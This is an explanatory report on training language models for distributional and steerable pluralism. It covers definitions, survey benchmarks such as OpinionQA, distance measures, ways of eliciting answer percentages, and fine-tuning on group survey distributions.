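# Training language models for distributional and steerable pluralism: methods, measured gains and how far they generalize

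## What distributional and steerable pluralism are, and where training can change them

Pluralistic alignment is AI alignment research that tries to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent the values and opinions of many different people. Most other alignment work aims at a single set of preferences. One goal of pluralistic alignment is distributional pluralism, which means that a model gives each answer about as often as a stated human population does. Another is steerable pluralism, which means that its answers faithfully reflect a viewpoint, value or group named in the prompt.

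A survey question shows the difference. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, use one about discrimination at work: how likely is it these days that a woman misses out on a job or promotion while an equally or less qualified man gets it? Respondents can choose "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "very unlikely", or they can refuse. Suppose that US adults who answer split 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the four choices, in that order. (These shares are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

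If asked this question a thousand times, a distributionally pluralistic model would answer "very likely" about 300 times, "somewhat likely" about 400 times, and so on. A model that answered "somewhat likely" every time would not be distributionally pluralistic, even though that is the most popular human answer, because it would never express the views of the other 60% of the population.

For steerable pluralism, the prompt has to name a perspective. If the prompt tells the model to answer as someone convinced that employers now promote on merit alone, "very unlikely" is a faithful answer and "very likely" is not, whatever the national shares are. A third goal, Overton pluralism, is for a single reply to set out the range of reasonable views on the question. It needs no percentages or named perspective, and it matters here only because some training methods target it alongside the other two.

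### The definitions

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) formally defined all three ideas, and later methods build on these definitions. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes *A* if, for a query *x* and any attribute *a* in *A*, it produces a response that faithfully reflects *a*, meaning that the response is consistent with *a* or follows from it. The attributes can be values, schools of political or philosophical thought, or groups of people with a shared culture, and one attribute can combine several of these.

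A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give any particular response to a prompt as people in that population are. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer, meaning every answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or substantial support in the population.

Steerable pluralism is defined relative to a set of attributes and distributional pluralism relative to a population, so it makes little sense to call a model pluralistic without saying which attributes or population. A model can also have one property without the other. It might reproduce the national split of opinion perfectly but ignore every group that a prompt names, or it might follow any stated value but give one fixed answer whenever the prompt states none.

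They meet when the named attribute is itself a group of people. Asked to answer as residents of the American South, a model has no single correct answer to give, because Southerners disagree with each other. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and a natural way to settle it is to require the group's own spread of answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional target in a form that covers this case:

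P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* in the context *g*, and the right side is the share of people in *g* who give that answer. When *g* is all US adults, matching the two is plain distributional pluralism. When *g* is Southerners and the prompt names them, it is a demanding version of steerable pluralism, and much of the survey-based training research pursues this version.

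Neither property is always desirable. A model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will also voice its harmful opinions in proportion, and a company running a customer support line wants predictable answers rather than a sample of public opinion. Steerability requires someone to decide which attributes a user may invoke, and a broadly defined attribute encourages stereotyping. Sorensen and colleagues raise all of these points and add that, for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each response. This helps explain why the field relies so heavily on multiple-choice surveys, where the data exist.

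### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

Comparing a model with a population requires percentages from the model too. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token from those probabilities. A single reply doesn't show the probabilities, but anyone with access to them can read them directly.

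Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the usual procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They show the model a survey question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on, and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to one, ignoring all other tokens. If a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.45 on B, 0.10 on C, 0.05 on D and the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, dividing each letter's probability by 0.90 gives an opinion distribution of roughly 33%, 50%, 11% and 6%. They exclude the "refused" option from this calculation and compute the model's refusal probability separately.

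Researchers steer the model towards a group by adding text before the question. This text can be an answer to an earlier survey question (about party affiliation, for example), a short first-person biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

Another way to get percentages from a model is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. One can also, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes, ask for 30 sampled answers in one output, or ask the model to state the percentages directly. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable, since a model can state the correct national split and still answer "somewhat likely" nearly every time it is asked.

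Option probabilities and counted answers should agree more closely, at least when the model answers straight away. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested this on OLMo-7B, a small open model, and found that the counted answers stayed very close to the option probabilities over 100 runs per question. The test covered only one model and one set of survey questions, which leaves open whether larger assistants behave the same way.

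### The stages of training

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, and the stages pull its answer probabilities in different directions.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

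Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in its training text. Suppose the four survey answers appear there in our invented shares of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of about 1.28. A model that puts 97% on "somewhat likely" and 1% on each of the others has an average penalty of about 2.78, because the penalty is large whenever one of the other answers appears. So pretraining pushes towards a kind of distributional pluralism, though no one intended it to, and the population it reflects is the people who wrote the text, which is quite different from the adult population of any country.

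Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Training on examples of instructions and good responses is called instruction tuning.

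Preference training came next. Contractors ranked responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response to a prompt a single score for how much people would like it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that its responses scored higher.

### Why training towards one preferred answer might narrow a model

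The reward step does not train a model to match a population's proportions. In the example of the four survey answers, a reward model with perfect information about the population could score each answer by the share of people who choose it: 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that matches the population would then earn an average reward of 0.30, while one that always answers "somewhat likely" would earn 0.40. Even an accurate reward model can therefore favor a policy that never gives the answers chosen by 60% of respondents. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

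Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users, because pretraining has the proportional property and alignment training lacks it. Sorensen gave an example in a Stanford lecture, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). When asked for a random number, a model after preference training will almost always pick 7, because human raters think 7 looks the most random and so reward it most. This report covers the evidence on how far post-training narrows models in practice later, with the methods meant to prevent it.

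A separate problem arises earlier, when the reward model is trained. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had a single rater to save money. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so if 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% prefer another, the minority shows up only as a smaller gap between the two scores. The scores don't record who was in the minority or whether the same people disagree with the majority every time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

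The two problems call for different remedies. Keeping separate scores for separate groups addresses the averaging and so helps with steering. It does not by itself restore proportions, because a model trained to maximise one group's reward is still rewarded for giving that group's favourite answer every time. The effect of post-training on steerability is also less clear in theory than its effect on distributions because, as Sorensen points out, following instructions is already a form of steerability, and post-training improves it.

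### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Most of the remedies involve fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each fine-tuned version of a model the size of GPT-3 is another complete copy of 175 billion weights to store.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that much of this research relies on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA uses

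W = W₀ + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* (the rank) is a small number that the developer chooses. Only A and B change during training. B starts out as all zeros, so the model begins exactly where the original left off. In GPT-3 a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, the matrices A and B together hold about 98,000.

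The saving matters for pluralism because a developer may want many versions of one model, perhaps one for each community. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. LoRA still requires access to the weights, so anyone who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

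### Four places to intervene

When the roadmap appeared in 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment procedure designed to improve distributional pluralism. They suggested training on more text from the target population or directly on survey data, but cautioned that training on survey data might not carry over to new questions. Researchers have since tried both, along with two other approaches.

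- **Answer distributions.** Suh and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its option probabilities for a given question and group move towards the shares that the survey recorded.
- **Reward models.** Developers can make the reward depend on who is judging, an approach that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists among the routes to steerable pluralism.
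- **Several models combined.** In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), small models fine-tuned on the text of different communities write comments on a question, and a larger main model uses those comments when it answers.
- **The post-training objective.** Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, start from a base model and train it on a broad mix of tasks that have many valid answers, so that it learns to spread its probabilities instead of settling on one response.

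These approaches differ in what a developer must have before starting.

| Intervention | Human data | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distributions | Survey results broken down by group | Weights |
| Reward models | Preference judgements, with group labels or enough answers per person to infer a type | Weights, to train the model against the reward |
| Several models combined | Text written by or for each community | Outputs; token probabilities for the distributional version |
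| Post-training objective | Many datasets with varied valid answers, including individuals' judgements | Weights of the base model |

The data limit what all four approaches can achieve. As Wu and Bodhwani observe, training cannot recover an answer that nobody offered to the respondents, or correct for feedback from an unrepresentative group. Access to the model is the more immediate constraint for people outside the large AI companies. Only the combined approach works with a main model whose weights are private, and its distributional version also requires the company to release token probabilities. Without them, a user would have to estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times.

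## Choosing the human target and the measure before training

When researchers report that training brought a model 40% closer to human opinion, the number depends on choices they made before training: whose answers to compare the model's answers with, how to get percentages out of the model, and how to measure the distance between those percentages and the human ones. Different choices can make the same training run look like a large gain, no gain or a loss.

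### Whose answers count

The human reference is the group of people whose recorded answers define success. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups that share an attribute such as age or religion. One survey can supply several references. For example, the same interviews may provide the answers of all US adults and those of Americans over 65, and a model can match one set but not the other.

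Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which a measure of the whole population misses large errors about the groups within it. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In the first group 80% choose A, and in the second 20% do, so A gets 50% overall. A model reverses the groups, giving A 20% of the time when answering as the first and 80% when answering as the second. Its overall figure is also 50%, so its error against the whole population is zero, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Training only against the overall figure would not correct these errors.

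The errors can cancel because the overall distribution is a weighted average of the group distributions:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P_H(y | x, g)

Here w_g is the share of the population in group *g*, and the groups must cover everyone without overlapping. The group distributions are a stricter target than the population average. A model that matches every group also matches the average if the weights are correct, but matching the average reveals little about the groups because many different sets of group distributions produce the same average.

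Finer groups aren't always better, though, because each extra attribute leaves fewer respondents in each group. A national survey might include many women and many people over 65, but very few Buddhist women over 65. A model that is accurate for age groups and for genders separately may also still be wrong about combinations of the two.

Research on pluralism often lacks a well-defined human reference. Wu and Bodhwani coded 70 works from this literature and its neighbors, and only 29 both stated a kind of pluralism and used a reference grounded in data about real people. Many of the others rely on online communities, invented personas, values or groups inferred by a model. Because one work can test several things, the 29 works account for 38 entries, of which 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism. The reference is a country or region in 17 entries,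 a subgroup in 14 and a whole population in 7. These counts depend on Wu and Bodhwani's search and coding rules, so they give at best a rough picture of the field.

### What the main benchmarks contain

Four datasets recur in this research. Two record how real populations answered survey questions, and the other two contain moral situations but don't report what share of any population gave each answer.

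**OpinionQA** has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, with the answers of US adults as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which typically have thousands of respondents each. The dataset uses weights to correct for unrepresentative samples where Pew supplies them.

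Two scores on OpinionQA may not be comparable, because researchers often use only part of it. Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on about 500 contentious questions, on which groups often disagree. Suh and colleagues evaluated on roughly that many, and *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used a random sample of 100 of them. A model that ignores the group named in the prompt should do worse on the contentious questions than on the full set. Santurkar and colleagues also asked people to use the dataset to find failures and not to optimize for it indiscriminately.

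**GlobalOpinionQA** does the same for countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. One question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The Anthropic model they tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a single distribution per country hides the variation within it.

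Their results also show why a test of steering needs human data for the group in question. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians give that answer. The prompt had a strong effect, and in the expected direction, but it took the model from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest measuring steering by how much closer the model gets to the named group's actual answers:

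Δ_g = D(P₀, P_H^g) − D(P_g, P_H^g)

P₀ is the model's distribution without steering, P_g is its distribution when told to answer as group *g*, P_H^g is the group's own distribution, and D is any measure of distance. A positive value means steering helped. The formula doesn't include the size of the model's shift.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) is for steering by values. It introduced ValuePrism, a collection of values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations, and Kaleido, a model trained to generate them. A tester can put a value from the collection into a model's prompt and check whether the model's judgment of the situation is consistent with that value. GPT-4 wrote the entries, and people from varied backgrounds checked their quality. Their approval is evidence that a value is relevant to a situation, but it does not show how many people hold the value or how they would weigh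 it against others.

**MoralChoice** presents scenarios with two possible actions each. The scenarios come from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which reports tests of 28 models. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), 687 of the scenarios have low ambiguity, with one clearly better action, and 680 have high ambiguity, with two unattractive actions. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a driver has hit a deer and must either leave it badly injured on the road or kill it to end its pain. Most of the 28 models chose the common-sense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones.

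To use MoralChoice as a test of distributional pluralism, a researcher has to supply the target, for example by assuming that an ambiguous scenario should produce an even split. That may be sensible for hard dilemmas, but if 85% of people would kill the deer, a model that answered 50–50 would earn a perfect score while misrepresenting them.

### Four measures, and one case where they disagree

Suppose a survey question has three ordered answers, "a lot", "some" and "none", which people choose in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. How good is the model?

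*Mode accuracy* is how often a model's most likely answer is also the most common human answer. Here both are "a lot", so the model gets full marks. It would also get full marks if it put all its probability on "a lot", or if the human shares were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

*Total variation* is the share of probability that is on the wrong answers:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The model is off by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8, and half of that is 0.40. The formula halves the total because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

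*Jensen–Shannon distance* compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M, which in this case is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)), and takes the average for the two distributions:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.18, and the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is its square root, is 0.42. With natural logarithms, they are 0.12 and 0.35. A reader who doesn't know which version a paper uses can easily see a difference between two methods where none exists. The calculation uses the midpoint because the Kullback–Leibler divergence directly from the human answers to the model's would be infinite, as the model gives no probability to an answer that 20% of people chose.

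*Wasserstein distance* also takes account of the order of the answers. It is the smallest total of probability moved times steps moved that turns one distribution into the other. The easiest way to compute it is with running totals. After the first answer the human total is 0.5 and the model's is 0.9, and after the second they are 0.8 and 1.0. The differences, 0.4 and 0.2, add up to a distance of 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is one less than the number of answers, and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score (0.70 for this model).

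A useful comparison is a predictor that has no information about people and gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Measure | Model (0.9, 0.1, 0) | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | Correct | No single top answer |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein distance, not normalized | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The model does better on mode accuracy but does worse on every other measure by a factor of two or more. Training it until its answers were close to uniform would improve all three distances, while mode accuracy would fall or stay the same. Mode accuracy is a reasonable measure for predicting which option will win a vote, but it doesn't measure distributional pluralism.

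The same conflict occurs in real results. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) asked 17 models to predict which of several Reddit comments a given community would prefer, and in what proportions. It estimated the true proportions from the comments' votes. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.113) but also the lowest accuracy on the top answer (9.6%). Grok-4 had almost the same divergence (0.114) and the highest accuracy (34.5%). One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly flat predictions, which are never very far from the truth but rarely single out a winner. Either number alone would give a misleading picture of DeepSeek-R1.

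The three distances also differ in how they treat the order of answers. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because most survey answers have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", Wasserstein distance puts a model that always answers "a fair amount" closer than one that always answers "not at all", while total variation puts both at the maximum of 1. Wasserstein distance is less suitable when the answers have no natural order, as with "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation", because the result then depends on the order in which they are listed. Durmus and colleagues avoid this problem in GlobalOpinionQA by using 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order.

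A model can score well on any of these averages and still leave out a small minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group whose answers split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across three options, and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Total variation is 0.1, an excellent score by the standards of this research, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting separately whether a model leaves out any answer that a meaningful number of people chose.

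### When is a lower distance a real gain?

A distance of 0.25 means little without something to compare it with. Two useful reference points are the score of an uninformed predictor and the score that other people from the same group would get.

The uniform baseline is the score of a predictor that gives every answer the same probability. Meister and colleagues found that its total variation averaged 0.363 across OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of questions about books. They also scored a predictor that puts all its probability on the most common human answer. This predictor has perfect mode accuracy by construction, but its total variation was about 0.71, almost twice as bad as the uniform baseline.

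The uniform baseline depends on the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA alone it was 0.486, because people in many countries lean heavily towards one answer, which makes a flat guess worse. When a population is evenly divided, a flat guess scores very well. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, probably because both the model's answers and Mongolian answers to the World Values Survey were close to uniform. Comparing each country's score with that country's own uniform baseline would have exposed the problem.

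The sampling floor, at the other end, is the distance between two samples of the same human group. Suppose two pollsters each interview 100 people from a population whose true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their results will differ by a total variation of about 0.08 on average, by chance alone. With 1,000 people each, the average falls to about 0.02. No model can be expected to do better than this floor, and a difference between two models that is smaller than the floor may be noise. Dividing the human reference into smaller subgroups raises the floor because each subgroup has fewer respondents.

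Suh and colleagues estimated the floor by repeatedly sampling the actual respondents and comparing each sample with the full group. On OpinionQA, the floor was a Wasserstein distance of 0.031, against 0.178 for the uniform baseline. On questions from the General Social Survey, the floor was 0.033 and the baseline 0.208. The useful range on these benchmarks therefore starts at about 0.03 rather than zero.

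The floor makes it possible to calculate the share of the gap closed:

share closed = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before − floor)

For example, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned one small model and reduced its distance from 0.173, with its best prompt, to 0.106. This cut the distance by 39% and closed 47% of the gap. Measured from their weakest prompt, at 0.195, fine-tuning would have closed 54% of the gap. The choice of starting prompt matters almost as much as the choice between these two ways of reporting the result, and a trained model should have to beat the best prompt available.

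If the original model is worse than a uniform guess, a new model can close a large share of the gap without any knowledge of what people think. The model in the worked example has a total variation of 0.40. If the floor is 0.02, replacing that model with a uniform guess lowers the distance to 0.17, which closes 61% of the gap. A convincing result must beat both the uniform guess and the original model.

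### Getting percentages out of the model

The method used to get percentages from a model can greatly change its score. In the most direct comparison, Meister and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. They steered each model towards a group in two ways: by naming the group, or by naming it and showing five other questions with the group's real answer shares.

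They then compared option probabilities, sequences of 30 answers and stated percentages. The table gives the average total variation from the human answers, where lower is better.

| Source of the percentages | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Option probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
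| Uniform baseline | 0.363 | 0.363 |

GPT-4 was much worse than a uniform guess when scored on its option probabilities, but among the best models tested when scored on the percentages it stated. A paper could report either score as GPT-4's distributional alignment.

Temperature scaling accounts for much of the difference for GPT-4. It raises each option probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to one, and any τ above 1 flattens the distribution. With τ = 2, the probabilities in the worked example go from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), and total variation falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The order of the answers stays the same, and the third answer still has zero probability. Meister and colleagues chose the best τ for each dataset and steering method using the human answers themselves, so 0.273 is an optimistic figure. Still, adjusting this one parameter halved GPT-4's error,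 which suggests that the main fault was overconfidence. It barely helped Llama 3. Any training method that claims to improve option probabilities should be compared with temperature scaling, which takes much less compute.

Some of the sequences' error comes from their length, because 30 answers are too few to pin down a distribution. Even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution differ from it by an average total variation of 0.115. But the sequences' error exceeded that of the stated percentages by amounts that varied widely between models: 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Meister and colleagues call this extra error the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

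The gap is easier to see in a test where the researchers told the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability it gave to "H" as the next token was often far from the number in the prompt, while the percentages it stated and the share of heads in its sequences of 30 flips were much closer. Missing information can't explain this, because the prompt gave the probability.

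Estimating a group's answers more accurately than people do is a weak test of a model's stated percentages. Crowd workers who estimated how groups would answer the OpinionQA and book questions had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. But people are known to be poor judges of what the other political party believes, and their guesses are no substitute for a survey.

Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities systematically underestimate how well models can represent groups, and they encourage researchers to use the alternatives. That is good advice for estimating public opinion, but the alternatives are less convincing as tests of distributional pluralism, because a model that states the right split may still give the same answer nearly every time.

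Later work supports this worry. Liu and colleagues had chosen stated percentages as their measure in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* because of the earlier comparison. In *Speak vs. Know*, they tested how well those percentages describe a model's behavior by asking three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as typical residents of particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest option probability, which is the one the model gives if it always picks its most likely token.

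The stated percentages matched the human distributions better, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for option probabilities. The advantage came from the spread of the distributions, since the two were about equally good at identifying the top human answer or one close to it on the answer scale. Human answers averaged 0.77 on a measure of spread that runs from 0, when all probability is on one answer, to 1, when it is uniform. Stated percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and option probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

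Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mix of a model's option probabilities and its stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the mix had the same top answer as the option probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. However, average total variation from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mix might be useful to a researcher who wants one summary of a model, but it doesn't make the model more pluralistic because it leaves the model's own answers unchanged.

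The disagreement also appears in tasks with many options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose destinations for air travelers. When asked repeatedly for a single destination, it gave almost no variety, but when asked for a distribution, it spread its percentages over 34 or 35 places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.61 to 0.64, out of a maximum of 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm.

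Training can reverse which method of eliciting a distribution looks more accurate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares the percentages that models state with answers sampled by prompting them repeatedly as different individuals. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when stating percentages. Models built specifically to predict human behavior tended to be more accurate when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages. A developer who fine-tunes a model on human answers and then tests only its stated percentages could miss most of the improvement.

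## Fine-tuning on the survey answers of groups within one country

The most direct way to change a model's distribution of answers is to train it on the distribution of people's answers. Suh and colleagues did this with SubPOP, a dataset they built from US opinion polls that records how different groups of Americans answered thousands of survey questions. They fine-tuned four open models to reproduce a group's answers when the prompt names that group. They wanted to help pollsters try out questions before running a survey, but a model that did this task perfectly would also be steerably pluralistic in the demanding sense, because it would match each named group's distribution of answers.

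### From a poll to a training example

Each training example combines a question, a group and an answer distribution. For the question about women missing out on jobs, the group might be people in the South, and the distribution is the share of Southern respondents who chose each answer, counting refusal as an answer. The shares use Pew's survey weights, so an answer's share is the total weight of the group members who chose it divided by the total weight of all group members who answered the question.

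The prompt presents the group as an answer to an earlier survey question. For Southerners, it starts with a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, followed by four regions and the answer "South". An instruction to keep the previous answers in mind comes next, then the survey question with its lettered options. The prompt stops where the next letter should come, and the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and so on are its prediction for Southerners.

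Training adjusts the model to bring this prediction closer to the survey's distribution. Suh and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8, so they trained only a small correction to the original weights.

### The loss function

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Here it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's, averaged over all questions and groups:

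KL(P_H ‖ P_M) = Σ_a P_H(a) log(P_H(a) / P_M(a))

This direction, with the human shares in front, is called the forward divergence. Suppose Southerners split 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the four answers (these shares are also invented), and the model starts with most of its probability on "somewhat likely". With natural logarithms, the loss works out as follows.

| Answer | Southerners | Model before | Term in the loss | Model later | Term in the loss |
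|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.538 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Somewhat likely | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.302 | 0.50 | −0.089 |
| Not very likely | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| Very unlikely | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.02 |

Most of the initial loss comes from "very likely", which 30% of the group chose but the model gave a probability of only 5%. The model converts a raw score for each token into a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is the model's probability minus the human share. At the start, the slope is −0.25 for "very likely" and +0.45 for "somewhat likely", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. The slope reaches zero for every option when the model's probabilities equal the survey's. Reward training, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the most popular answer.

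The reverse divergence, KL(P_M ‖ P_H), weights the log ratios by the model's probabilities. Both versions are zero when the two distributions match, so the choice matters only when the fit is imperfect, as it always is in practice. In a polarized group, for example, 49% might strongly agree with a statement, 2% be neutral and 49% strongly disagree. Suppose a one-sided model gives these answers probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while an even model gives each answer one third. The forward loss is lower for the even model (0.32, against 1.24 for the one-sided model). The reverse loss is lower for the one-sided model (0.58, against 0.68 for the even model), even though that model gives almost no probability to the answer chosen by nearly half the group.

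Suh and colleagues chose the forward version because it penalizes a model for giving a low probability to an answer that people often choose. It is also more convenient because it differs from the cross-entropy used in pretraining only by a constant, and it still works when nobody in a small group chose an option, whereas the reverse version would divide by zero.

They measured success by Wasserstein distance, so they also tried it as the training loss in place of Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a trial with Llama-2-7B on part of OpinionQA, the two losses led to about the same Wasserstein distance on held-out questions, but training on Wasserstein distance left a higher Kullback–Leibler divergence. They kept Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss because it works even when the answers have no order.

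A low forward divergence also guarantees that the model's answers are about as varied as the group's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independently drawn answers are the same. They prove that the model's figure and the group's differ by at most the square root of the divergence. In the worked example, two random Southerners agree 30% of the time, while two answers from the untrained model agree 73% of the time. By the later stage the model's figure is 34.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points from the human figure; a divergence of 0.023 allows a gap of up to 15 points. The proof also holds for the reverse divergence, so it supports training on either one equally.

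### Two other ways to use the same data

A developer could instead train the model only on the most common answer, which is called one-hot training. Or the developer could turn the shares into individual answers, so that a split of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% becomes 15 copies of the question with the first answer, 20 with the second, 10 with the third and 5 with the fourth. Suh and colleagues compared both approaches with training on the shares themselves. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for Llama-2-7B.

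| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies per question and group | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies per question and group | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Answer shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

One-hot training on the same polls gets very little of the benefit on OpinionQA, because it teaches the model which answer to each question was most common but not how far it led the others.

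Copying works almost as well as using the shares. All four differences in the table are smaller than the error from rounding shares to whole copies, which Suh and colleagues put at about 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100. This contradicts their statement that the remaining difference is larger than the rounding error. The stronger reason to use the shares is that copying requires many more training examples. SubPOP has about 70,000 pairs of a question and a group, so 50 copies of each would make 3.5 million examples.

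Copying shows that a developer who has only individual answers can use them as they are. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Before this training, three of the models repeated answers too often. For a typical question and group, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical match rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model on every survey.

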